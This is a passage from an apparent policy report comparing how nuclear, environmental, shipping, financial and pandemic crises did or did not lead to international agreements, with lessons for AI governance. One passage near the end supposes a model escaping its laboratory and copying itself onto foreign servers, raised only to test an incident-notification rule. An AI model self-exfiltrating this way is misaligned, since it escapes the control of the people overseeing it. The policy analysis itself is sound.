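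By the time the negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev was refusing even one inspection and did not trust American assurances about spying. But on 2 July he had dropped his demand that any agreement cover underground tests, either by a ban or by a moratorium. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water from outside its rival's territory, so a treaty limited to those tests needed no inspectors. The negotiators finished it in ten days. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September.

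The treaty was a success for public health, but it barely slowed the arms race because it left out underground tests. To win the Joint Chiefs' support, Kennedy promised an aggressive underground testing programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. An essay in The New York Review of Books later called the treaty "a bonanza for the military", because underground tests helped to perfect missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Kimball and Boese add that much of the public pressure for a full ban ended once the fallout stopped.

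An AI agreement made in the same way would cover what outsiders can already observe, perhaps the construction of very large data centres. Governments might reach it quickly after a scare. Developers would then have a reason to move their work into smaller or better hidden facilities, as the weapons laboratories moved their nuclear tests underground.

### Other reasons for a treaty in 1963

Several influences on the test ban had little to do with Cuba. The political scientists Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, call the treaty "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage from testing. On this view, the important shock was the Bravo test, which led to the treaty only after nine years and a large protest movement. The treaty's terms support this view, since they banned the tests that spread fallout but allowed underground tests, which mostly contained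 it.

Burr and Montford give more weight to the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. Kennedy hoped that a treaty with Moscow would isolate Beijing and make a Chinese bomb less likely. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with Mao Zedong by mid-1963, so he had less to lose by signing with the West. *A Constructed Peace* (1999), by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, treats the test ban as part of a wider settlement over Germany, in which the Soviet Union gained some assurance that West Germany would not acquire nuclear weapons.

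Goodby also credits Macmillan, who kept pressing for talks when the State Department had other priorities, and ACDA, which kept the proposal under consideration in Washington. He thinks that without the agency, Kennedy would probably have put off the key decisions until a second term. Goodby worked there, so he may overrate its influence, but the dates of the drafts support at least part of his claim.

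These explanations are compatible. Fallout and fear of proliferation had for years given both governments a reason to want a treaty, and the crisis gave their leaders a reason to want one soon. It is harder to show that they would have failed without the crisis, since negotiators had come close to an agreement in 1960.

### From the test ban to SALT

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968, more than five years after the Cuban missile crisis. It let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, but committed those states to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept checks by the IAEA. India, Israel and Pakistan did not join.

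Fear that more states would acquire nuclear weapons explains the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty better than the Cuban missile crisis does. Ireland had proposed the idea at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly endorsed it in 1961. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The historian Francis Gavin has argued that China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, pushed the United States towards a much firmer policy on proliferation. The main obstacle to the treaty was an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet Union saw as a way for West Germany to get nuclear weapons. Negotiators made progress once the United States dropped the plan. Agreement between the superpowers was also unusually easy because most of the restrictions applied to other countries.

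The Cuban Missile Crisis is more clearly connected to the Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of accidents that might cause a nuclear explosion, and of planned missile launches that the other side could mistake for an attack. On the same day they agreed to add satellite links to the hotline. Like the original hotline agreement of 1963, these agreements were meant to stop a misunderstanding from starting a war.

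The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the larger limits on 26 May 1972, almost ten years after the Cuban missile crisis. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, neither of whom had led his country in 1962, signed both agreements.

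A failed proposal from 1964 provides a fairly direct test of whether fear or parity mattered more. In January of that year, fifteen months after the crisis, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union refused because a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent. In 1962 it had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. By about 1970 it had overtaken the American total of 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and could accept a freeze without falling behind. Fear was presumably stronger in 1964, but the agreement came when the forces were roughly equal.

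The Cuban missile crisis may have helped to bring about SALT by first intensifying the arms race. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly told an American negotiator after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Moscow was already developing some of its new missiles, but the humiliation strengthened the case for building them. If AI follows this pattern, a country that is behind may respond to a frightening confrontation by trying to catch up, and accept limits only afterwards.

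Satellites removed the other obstacle. The United States recovered its first successful spy satellite photographs in August 1960, and by the end of the decade both sides could count missile silos and submarines under construction from orbit. The 1972 agreements relied on these "national technical means" and prohibited either side from interfering with them or deliberately hiding what they were meant to detect. The two sides had not settled their dispute over inspectors, but technology let negotiators avoid it for a second time, and the agreements required no on-site inspections. They also left unrestricted the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count, and both sides went on to add thousands.

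### India in 1974 and Iraq in 1991

Two later shocks involved countries that were closer to a bomb than others had assumed. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water, and India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it, but it showed exporters that their civilian sales could help to make a bomb.

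After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven nuclear supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had grown to fifteen members by the time it published common export guidelines in early 1978. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export laws. The two Cold War rivals cooperated because the restrictions fell on buyers and a few countries controlled the supply. Although no legislature had to ratify the guidelines, they were not published until more than three years after the test.

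Iraq was a worse embarrassment because it belonged to the NPT and had been receiving IAEA inspectors. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to open its nuclear facilities. Inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work in buildings close to those they had been visiting for years. Their earlier checks had mainly confirmed that Iraq's declared material was still where it should be, and they had little means of finding anything undeclared.

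The Nuclear Suppliers Group reacted first, extending its controls in 1992 to equipment that has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The IAEA took longer to change its inspections, and its board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, six years after the discovery. Under the protocol, states must report much more of their nuclear activity, including research and uranium mining, and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. It binds only states that choose to conclude such a protocol with the agency, and more than 140 have done so.

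Iraq is the clearest case in this history of a shock that improved verification. The failure had an identifiable cause, and an existing institution could fix it. The shock also changed views on what inspectors needed to look for. But Iraq had just lost a war, so the Security Council could force it to admit inspectors. No one could have forced the Soviet Union to admit them in 1963, and no one could force the United States or China to do so now.

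### Whether crises cause arms control

The test-ban negotiations went through three superpower crises in thirty months, with Khrushchev in power throughout. The U-2 affair of 1960 ended the best chance of an agreement, and the testing moratorium ended during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Only the Cuban missile crisis was followed by a treaty. This suggests that danger alone does not produce arms control, since Goodby recalls that war also seemed a serious possibility in 1961.

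The difference seems to lie in what the two governments learned about each other from each crisis. The U-2 flight confirmed Soviet fears that the West wanted to spy, which made inspections even less acceptable. The Cuban crisis frightened both leaders at once, and its peaceful end showed each that the other would step back when it had to. In the simple race model from the start of this report, the Cuban crisis raised both the expected cost of racing and each side's confidence in the other's restraint, while the U-2 affair mainly lowered that confidence.

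Other crises, including the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, led to no arms control treaty. India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and have never agreed to limit their arsenals. Some crises set arms control back. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the start of SALT by more than a year, and the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 led President Jimmy Carter to ask the Senate to put off its vote on the second SALT treaty.

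An agreement can also follow a crisis without being caused by it. American forces went on nuclear alert during the Middle East war of October 1973, and eight months later Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. That is about as long as the gap between the Cuban missile crisis and the hotline agreement, but Nixon and Brezhnev had been meeting every year since 1972 and were already working through an arms control agenda. Similarly, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles came four years after the Able Archer war scare of 1983, and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between.

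The historian Jon Buchleiter argues in *Crises as Catalysts* that moments of extreme nuclear danger have historically led to important steps towards arms control. He gives much of the credit for the 1963 agreements to earlier work by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Writing in October 2022, he hoped that Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine might eventually also lead to progress on arms control, although he thought this more likely under a successor to Vladimir Putin. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired three years later without a replacement.

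## Accidents, environmental shocks, pandemics and financial crises that led to agreements

Civilian disasters have sometimes led to treaties faster than the Cuban Missile Crisis did. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, Cold War rivals adopted two binding conventions in five months. Most other agreements that followed such disasters took two to seven years, and those that required more of governments or companies tended to take longer.

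### Chernobyl and the silence that followed

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Its graphite core could burn and it had no steel and concrete shell to contain the gases, so radioactive material rose about 1,500 metres into the air, according to the lawyer Berthold Moser in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). The Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, a neighbouring city of 40,000 people, on 27 April (The Spokesman-Review, *Chernobyl Timeline*), but did not warn other countries.

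The first warning of the Chernobyl accident came from Sweden. Greenwald (1986), in *Deadly Meltdown*, reports that technicians at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm noticed disturbing readings at 9 a.m. on 28 April 1986. Radioactive dust on a worker's shoes turned out to have come from Ukraine, 900 miles away. Sweden demanded information for a full day before Moscow issued a 44-word statement, according to press reports collected in Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*. An IAEA spokesman told reporters that the agency did not hear of the accident until 29 April (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

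Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, first spoke publicly about the Chernobyl accident on 14 May 1986. *Gorbachev Urges A-Plant Warnings* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that he accused the West of exaggerating the accident but also proposed an international early-warning system for nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union had initially kept silent about Chernobyl, so its support for a duty to report accidents removed the most likely opponent of a treaty.

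The IAEA's board decided a week later to convene government experts. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed by consensus on two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and the other on helping a country that had suffered one. The experts could write these rules without knowing exactly why the reactor had exploded. The Soviet Union did not give a full account of the disaster until 25 August, ten days after the meeting ended.

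The IAEA's member states adopted the conventions on 26 September. The notification convention took effect a month later, on 27 October, because it needed the consent of only three states, which could give it by signature alone. The assistance convention took effect in February 1987. The notification convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

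### How much the IAEA had already written

The IAEA had been discussing emergency assistance since 1958. In the 1960s its members considered a multilateral agreement but gave up on it as unattainable. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania revived interest, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention. Others expected a treaty to take too long, so the IAEA first wrote voluntary guidelines that negotiators might use later.

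The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) traces this work to an expert group that met in June 1982. The guidelines on assistance came out in January 1984, and those on notification a year later. When the government experts arrived in July 1986, the IAEA's staff gave them both sets, along with a working draft of each agreement. The final agreements drew on the guidelines. The 1984 guidelines had asked countries to name contact points and plan jointly for accidents, and the preamble of the assistance convention mentions the agency's work on guidelines.

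But the guidelines had not led the Soviet Union, an IAEA member, to warn anyone in April 1986. The experts also weakened the draft assistance agreement on an important point. It had required a state to use its "best endeavours" to provide help on request, which Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, described as a genuine obligation that "does not go very far". The final convention requires a state only to decide promptly whether it can help and to say so. The preparation had saved the negotiators time, but it did not get governments to accept stronger obligations than they wanted.

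The notification convention has a larger gap. It applies to radioactive releases that cross or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Norbert Pelzer, a nuclear lawyer, points out that the country where the accident happens decides whether its release meets this description. After Chernobyl, Moscow denied that the release would harm other countries, so in his view it could have stayed silent without breaking the convention. He concludes that the convention creates obligations "for the willing only". Reporting nuclear weapons accidents is optional because nuclear-armed states would not accept international rules on their weapons.

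Pelzer still regards the conventions as an improvement on customary law, which gave Sweden no clear right to a warning. They also encouraged neighbouring countries to conclude more specific agreements, and many did. Rules on preventing accidents took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and even then made it what lawyers call an "incentive convention", which sets safety goals and leaves each state to decide how to reach them.

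### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

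The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the chemical industry resisted wider controls and other uses kept growing. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) organised research on the problem and began treaty negotiations in 1982. Governments disagreed over what to restrict. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban CFC sprays, as they had largely done, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity that would have cost its producers little. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no limits on CFCs. Its parties promised to cooperate on research, and governments agreed to start work on a separate protocol with controls.

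Eight weeks later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. Ben Norman, who drew up the five conditions for a successful warning shot, writes in The Option Space that the ozone hole worked as one because nearly everything needed for a treaty was already in place. The institution was, since UNEP had been running negotiations for three years. His condition of clear attribution fits less well. The hole alarmed the public, but scientists had not expected it and disagreed about its cause, so the negotiators relied mainly on the older theory. Scientists announced strong evidence that chlorine was to blame, gathered on research flights over Antarctica, two weeks after the protocol was signed.

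Norman also credits DuPont, the largest CFC producer, with having developed profitable alternatives, which overstates the company's progress. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said that it could bring them to market in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay for them. That September it endorsed international limits, as did the American industry's main lobby group. An environmental organisation had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to force it to regulate CFCs, and American companies did not want to face restrictions that their European competitors escaped. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988. The expectation of limits had helped to produce the substitutes, which in turn helped to make limits possible.

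The Reagan administration was divided. The EPA and the State Department wanted eventual cuts of up to 95 per cent. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. But the president's economic advisers calculated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the controls would cost, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, supported the negotiators. Reagan approved a strong position in June 1987. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, then brokered the compromise with the Europeans.

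Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten extra years. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to join. Governments report their own production and trade, without routine international inspections. Members later agreed to phase out the chemicals, and according to Norman, the world has eliminated 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

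### Shipwrecks and bank failures

The *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912 with lifeboat places for only about half the people aboard. That was more than British law required, because the top category in the rules covered all ships of 10,000 tons or more, and the *Titanic* measured over 46,000. Governments met in London and signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea in January 1914. It required lifeboat places for everyone, a continuous radio watch on larger ships and a patrol to look for ice in the North Atlantic. The First World War stopped the convention from entering into force as planned in 1915. Several countries applied parts of it anyway, and a second convention replaced it in 1929.

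On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit rocks off Cornwall and spilled about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil, which polluted British and French beaches. Although governments already had a 1954 convention against dumping oily waste and a United Nations shipping agency to host the talks, they took more than six years to adopt MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, in November 1973. By 1976 only three states had ratified it, largely because many states were not ready to apply its rules on chemical cargoes. After more tanker accidents in the winter of 1976–77, governments adopted a protocol in 1978 that let states accept the oil rules first and postpone the chemical ones. The combined treaty entered into force in October 1983, more than sixteen years after the spill.

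Financial regulators moved faster by avoiding treaties. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board to monitor risks to the world's financial system. They formed it by enlarging the Financial Stability Forum, founded in 1999. The board's charter states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

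In December 2010, a committee of central banks and supervisors issued Basel III, the third version of its standard for bank capital. It raised the minimum common equity (mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses) from 2 to 4.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank with $100 billion of such assets, which had needed $2 billion of common equity, would now need $7 billion to pay dividends freely. Wilkinson and colleagues count the board and Basel III among the lasting results of the crisis, but national authorities could delay or soften the new standard when they wrote it into their own rules.

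### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

The respiratory disease SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002. Chinese officials told the World Health Organization (WHO) little until February 2003, and WHO issued a global alert in March. International rules at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China was not obliged under them to report SARS. WHO's members had asked for a revision of the rules in 1995, but the work moved slowly until SARS made it urgent. They adopted new International Health Regulations in May 2005.

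The regulations require a government to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Like the Chernobyl convention, they leave the first judgement to the country where the event occurs. But they let WHO use unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm or deny them, which makes it harder for the government to stay silent. They bind every WHO member that does not opt out within a set period, so they avoided the long wait for ratifications that delayed MARPOL.

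The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 killed more than 11,000 people but produced no new binding agreement. The International Health Regulations already required countries to report outbreaks, and critics blamed WHO for waiting months after the outbreak was confirmed to declare an emergency. WHO's members responded by reorganising its emergency work and creating a contingency fund. Most of the failures were within WHO or in poorly funded national health systems, and a new duty to report outbreaks would not have fixed them.

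COVID-19 was a much larger shock, yet WHO's members did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021, almost two years after the agency declared an emergency. By then rich countries had bought up most of the early vaccines. They wanted faster access to samples and genetic data from new outbreaks, while developing countries wanted a share of the vaccines that companies developed using them. China and the United States were also arguing about where the virus came from. In June 2024 governments amended the 2005 regulations. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after the United States had announced it was leaving WHO.

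The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, does not bind any country yet. WHO members postponed the hardest question, how to exchange pathogens for vaccines and treatments, to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). It therefore had none of the 60 ratifications it needs to enter into force in November 2026.

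The annex missed its original deadline of May 2026. In July, developed countries were still asking for anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. If a company can download a sequence anonymously, WHO cannot hold it to a promise to share the vaccine. At the September round, delegates were still debating what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

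A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027. The MARPOL negotiators resolved a similar difficulty by letting states ratify the easier part first. The Pandemic Agreement does not allow this, partly because developing countries would lose their bargaining power if the rest took effect without the annex.

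### Speed and the size of the promise

The intervals below run from the shock to the adoption or signature of the agreement. SARS and COVID-19 have no single obvious starting date, so their intervals start from WHO's global alert for SARS and its emergency declaration for COVID-19.

| Shock | Agreement | Months | Binding? | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, April 1912 | Safety-at-sea convention, January 1914 | 21 | Yes, but war prevented entry into force | National rules on lifeboats and radio |
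| *Torrey Canyon*, March 1967 | MARPOL, November 1973 | 79 | Yes, from 1983 | 1954 convention on oil pollution |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 (159 from the 1974 hypothesis) | Yes | Vienna Convention and a mandate for a protocol |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions, September 1986 | 5 | Yes | IAEA guidelines and working drafts |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 1994 | 98 | Yes, but mostly as general goals | Voluntary IAEA safety standards |
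| SARS, March 2003 | International Health Regulations, May 2005 | 26 | Yes | Older regulations and a revision begun in 1995 |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board, April 2009 | 7 | No | Financial Stability Forum |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Basel III, December 2010 | 27 | No, until written into national rules | Two earlier Basel standards |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 64 | Not yet in force | 2005 regulations, but no draft treaty |

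The table includes only shocks that led to agreements, so it cannot be used to estimate how often shocks do so. It is more useful for comparing what governments accepted quickly with what they accepted slowly. The two fastest results, after Chernobyl and Lehman Brothers, each came from an organisation that already had a text or a forum to build on. They also required very little of governments. The Chernobyl conventions did not close a reactor or open one to inspectors, and the Financial Stability Board could not give orders to a bank.

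Preparation did not guarantee a quick agreement. The *Torrey Canyon* negotiators had an older treaty and a specialised agency, and WHO had decades of experience with health rules. Their agreements were slow because they involved greater demands, with expensive changes to ships in one case and a share of scarce vaccines in the other. Chernobyl offers the closest comparison because the same accident and the same agency produced both a fast agreement and a slow one. Governments took five months to agree to warn each other of nuclear accidents and 98 months to adopt a treaty on running reactors safely.

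The Montreal Protocol is the main exception, because it imposed real cuts 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole. It was based on thirteen years of science, and it had few producers to regulate, who could expect to sell the replacements. These producers also preferred common rules to national ones that would favour foreign competitors. Many large banks had a similar reason to want Basel III to apply everywhere. AI companies might also come to prefer common rules if they faced strict ones at home. But nobody saw refrigerants as a source of military power, and Washington and Beijing see leadership in AI that way.

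After a shock, governments could probably agree within months to a binding duty to notify each other of AI incidents. If they copied the Chernobyl convention, the duty would have the same weaknesses. If a model escaped from an American laboratory and copied itself onto servers abroad, the US government would decide whether the escape was serious enough to report, and it would not have to report the loss of a military system. Negotiators could borrow a stronger rule from the 2005 International Health Regulations, which allow an outside body to act on unofficial reports and demand an answer.

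## Crises that produced no binding agreement

Governments adopted treaties within months of Chernobyl, but they have answered other disasters with guidelines, declarations or nothing. Those disasters include Bhopal, which killed far more people within days, and Fukushima, which received the same top rating of 7 on the international scale of nuclear accidents. These failures matter as much as the successes for judging what an AI warning shot might achieve, because a feature common to both cannot explain why only some crises lead to treaties.

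### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operator errors melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About 140,000 people left the area, but very little radioactivity escaped. Within hours, the State Department told its missions to start notifying foreign governments, according to the National Archives' *International Aspects of the Three Mile Island Incident I* (2018). American regulators then rewrote their rules on operator training and emergency planning, which left other countries with little to negotiate.

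From 1981 the United States sought a treaty on emergency help between countries, according to *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The accident at Three Mile Island had shown how much help a country might need. The technical staff on site grew from 10 to almost 2,000 in two weeks, and some specialists came from Italy and Japan. Of 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire in 1982, 44 thought they might not cope with a major radiation accident alone. But foreign engineers might face lawsuits if their advice went wrong, and nobody had settled who would command them or pay for them.

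Governments settled for the IAEA's voluntary guidelines, although their experts accepted the substance of the American proposal. Some governments worried about liability, and many thought a convention would intrude on domestic matters such as the regulation of reactors. In comments that GAO published on 30 September 1985, the State Department saw no prospect of imminent change. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded less than seven months later, which made the convention possible.

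By 1983 the Soviet Union and four of its allies had agreed to join an IAEA system for exchanging reports on reactor incidents. American officials were reluctant to share information because they feared that Moscow would receive their costly safety analysis and send little in return. The same suspicion could weaken an AI incident channel, since the country with more developers and more open reporting would give away more.

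Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are useful to compare because the same agency considered much the same rules on assistance after both accidents. The clearest difference is that Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders. Chernobyl was also far larger, and Moscow's silence angered its neighbours, whereas American cables had prevented such a grievance after Three Mile Island. Before Chernobyl, the State Department had listed whether a country had a duty to notify others of an accident as an open legal question. Moscow's silence probably did as much as the fallout to settle that question.

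Three Mile Island also led American power companies to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant, grade it and share performance data among the members. The companies accepted this scrutiny partly because another accident anywhere could have threatened all their plants. After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War copied the model when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989.

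The association needed no treaty, but it cannot close a reactor, and the company that ran Fukushima was a member. AI companies would also find it harder to let competitors inspect them. Most American power companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they risked losing few customers by sharing their mistakes.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. *Multinational Corporations in the Aftermath of Bhopal* (Chopra, 1994) reports early counts of 1,800 deaths and later ones of 4,200. Scroll.in's *Bhopal gas tragedy among world's major industrial accidents in a century* cites Indian government estimates of 15,000 deaths over the years. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9 per cent of the local firm that ran the plant.

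The plant had an American parent company, but the gas stayed within India. Chopra, who had advised Union Carbide's lawyers, writes that American and Indian domestic law governed every aspect of the case. He wanted enforceable global rules for multinational companies. Governments had been discussing a United Nations code of conduct for such companies since the 1970s, but they disagreed over its legal force and how much it should protect investors. They abandoned the talks in 1992. Chopra also blames the countries that import hazardous technology, because they often accept older and cheaper plants for the sake of jobs.

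In June 1985 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which employers and unions vote alongside governments, adopted a resolution on dangerous substances. Bhopal was part of the reason, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Foreign Labor* (1985). The Indian magazine Down To Earth reported that the ILO later prepared a treaty that would, for the first time in its work, emphasise people living near hazardous sites. The ILO's *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents* (1993) took effect in January 1997, a year after its second ratification.

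Bhopal therefore contributed to a binding agreement, but this took eight and a half years, and the ratifications listed in the UK Parliament's *Convention concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents (ILO Convention No. 174)* do not include the United States, where Union Carbide was based. The convention also requires little of countries that export dangerous technology. They must tell importing countries if they ban a process at home as a potential source of a major accident.

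A less deadly accident led to a treaty sooner. In November 1986, a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel washed pesticides into the Rhine, killing fish in several countries but no people. European governments and their partners adopted a convention on industrial accidents with cross-border effects in March 1992, fifteen months before the ILO convention. Sharing a river helped them reach agreement, but they also had closer ties and more common institutions than India and the United States.

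### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. More than 160,000 people fled, according to The Japan Times (2015). Russia and Switzerland soon proposed to make the IAEA's safety standards and expert reviews compulsory. Hibbs (2015) writes in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* that China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. That September the IAEA's members endorsed a voluntary action plan.

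Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with a two-sentence amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required governments to design new plants to prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination, and to apply the same objectives to existing plants. Countries with older reactors, especially the United States, argued that they would have to close many of those reactors. European regulators had required upgrades for years, in markets where monopolies could bear the cost. Reactor makers lobbied too, because their designs contain molten fuel in different ways and a precise rule might favour a competitor.

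The parties had agreed to decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the amendment Switzerland had proposed. In February 2015 they instead adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration, as the IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015) records. The declaration calls for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to existing plants, so each government can judge what is practicable. Diplomats told The Japan Times that the United States had derailed the amendment. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* also names Russia as an opponent, although Russia had wanted compulsory standards four years earlier.

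The amendment might have failed even if it had gone to a vote, because it needed ratification by three-quarters of the 77 parties, or 58 states. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, said that too many countries could not have ratified it for domestic reasons, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*. The European Union, acting on its own, wrote a similar safety objective into binding law in 2014.

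The IAEA handled both Chernobyl and Fukushima, but by 2011 governments already had conventions on notification, assistance and reactor safety. The remaining step was more demanding than those they had already taken. Fukushima also did less harm abroad. An early Japanese estimate put its release of radioactive material at about 10 per cent of Chernobyl's, according to Diplomatic Courier, and much of it fell on the Pacific.

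The 2015 refusal also continued an old policy, since the safety convention had always left technical standards to each state. If the United States and China agree on an incident channel and a duty to notify, only the harder steps may likewise remain to be taken after a later AI disaster.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware began locking computers and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and cost about $8 billion worldwide, according to figures that Wilkinson and colleagues cite. British hospitals cancelled appointments and operations. A researcher halted its spread that evening by buying a web domain.

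NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered through Ukrainian accounting software, reached multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk, and destroyed data while posing as ransomware. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion.

Neither attack led to binding limits on what states do in cyberspace. Microsoft had proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" that February to protect civilians from state attacks, but no major power took it up. On 23 June, between the two attacks, a UN group of government experts ended its talks without a consensus report after disputes over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 technology companies signed a voluntary accord, and France launched the non-binding Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. The cybercrime convention that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024 deals mainly with pursuing criminals.

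Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the "minimal international governance" after WannaCry to the lack of an institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures. They credit the attack with clarifying that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits. But in 2015 UN experts had already agreed on a norm against attacking critical infrastructure, so WannaCry at most drew attention to an existing rule.

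The missing institution only partly explains why no binding agreement followed. The United States and Britain took more than seven months each time to blame North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, and North Korea and Russia denied responsibility. Both programs used a hacking tool that reportedly came from the US National Security Agency. A verified ban would have restricted the United States and Britain as well as North Korea and Russia.

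### Which condition separates success from failure

The table scores thirteen shocks against the five conditions for a successful warning shot. The scores are judgements made with hindsight. The shocks in the first six rows count as successes because the states whose conduct mattered most signed or joined a binding agreement.

| Shock | Existing institution | Clear attribution | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Available solution | Result |
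|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 1912 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty |
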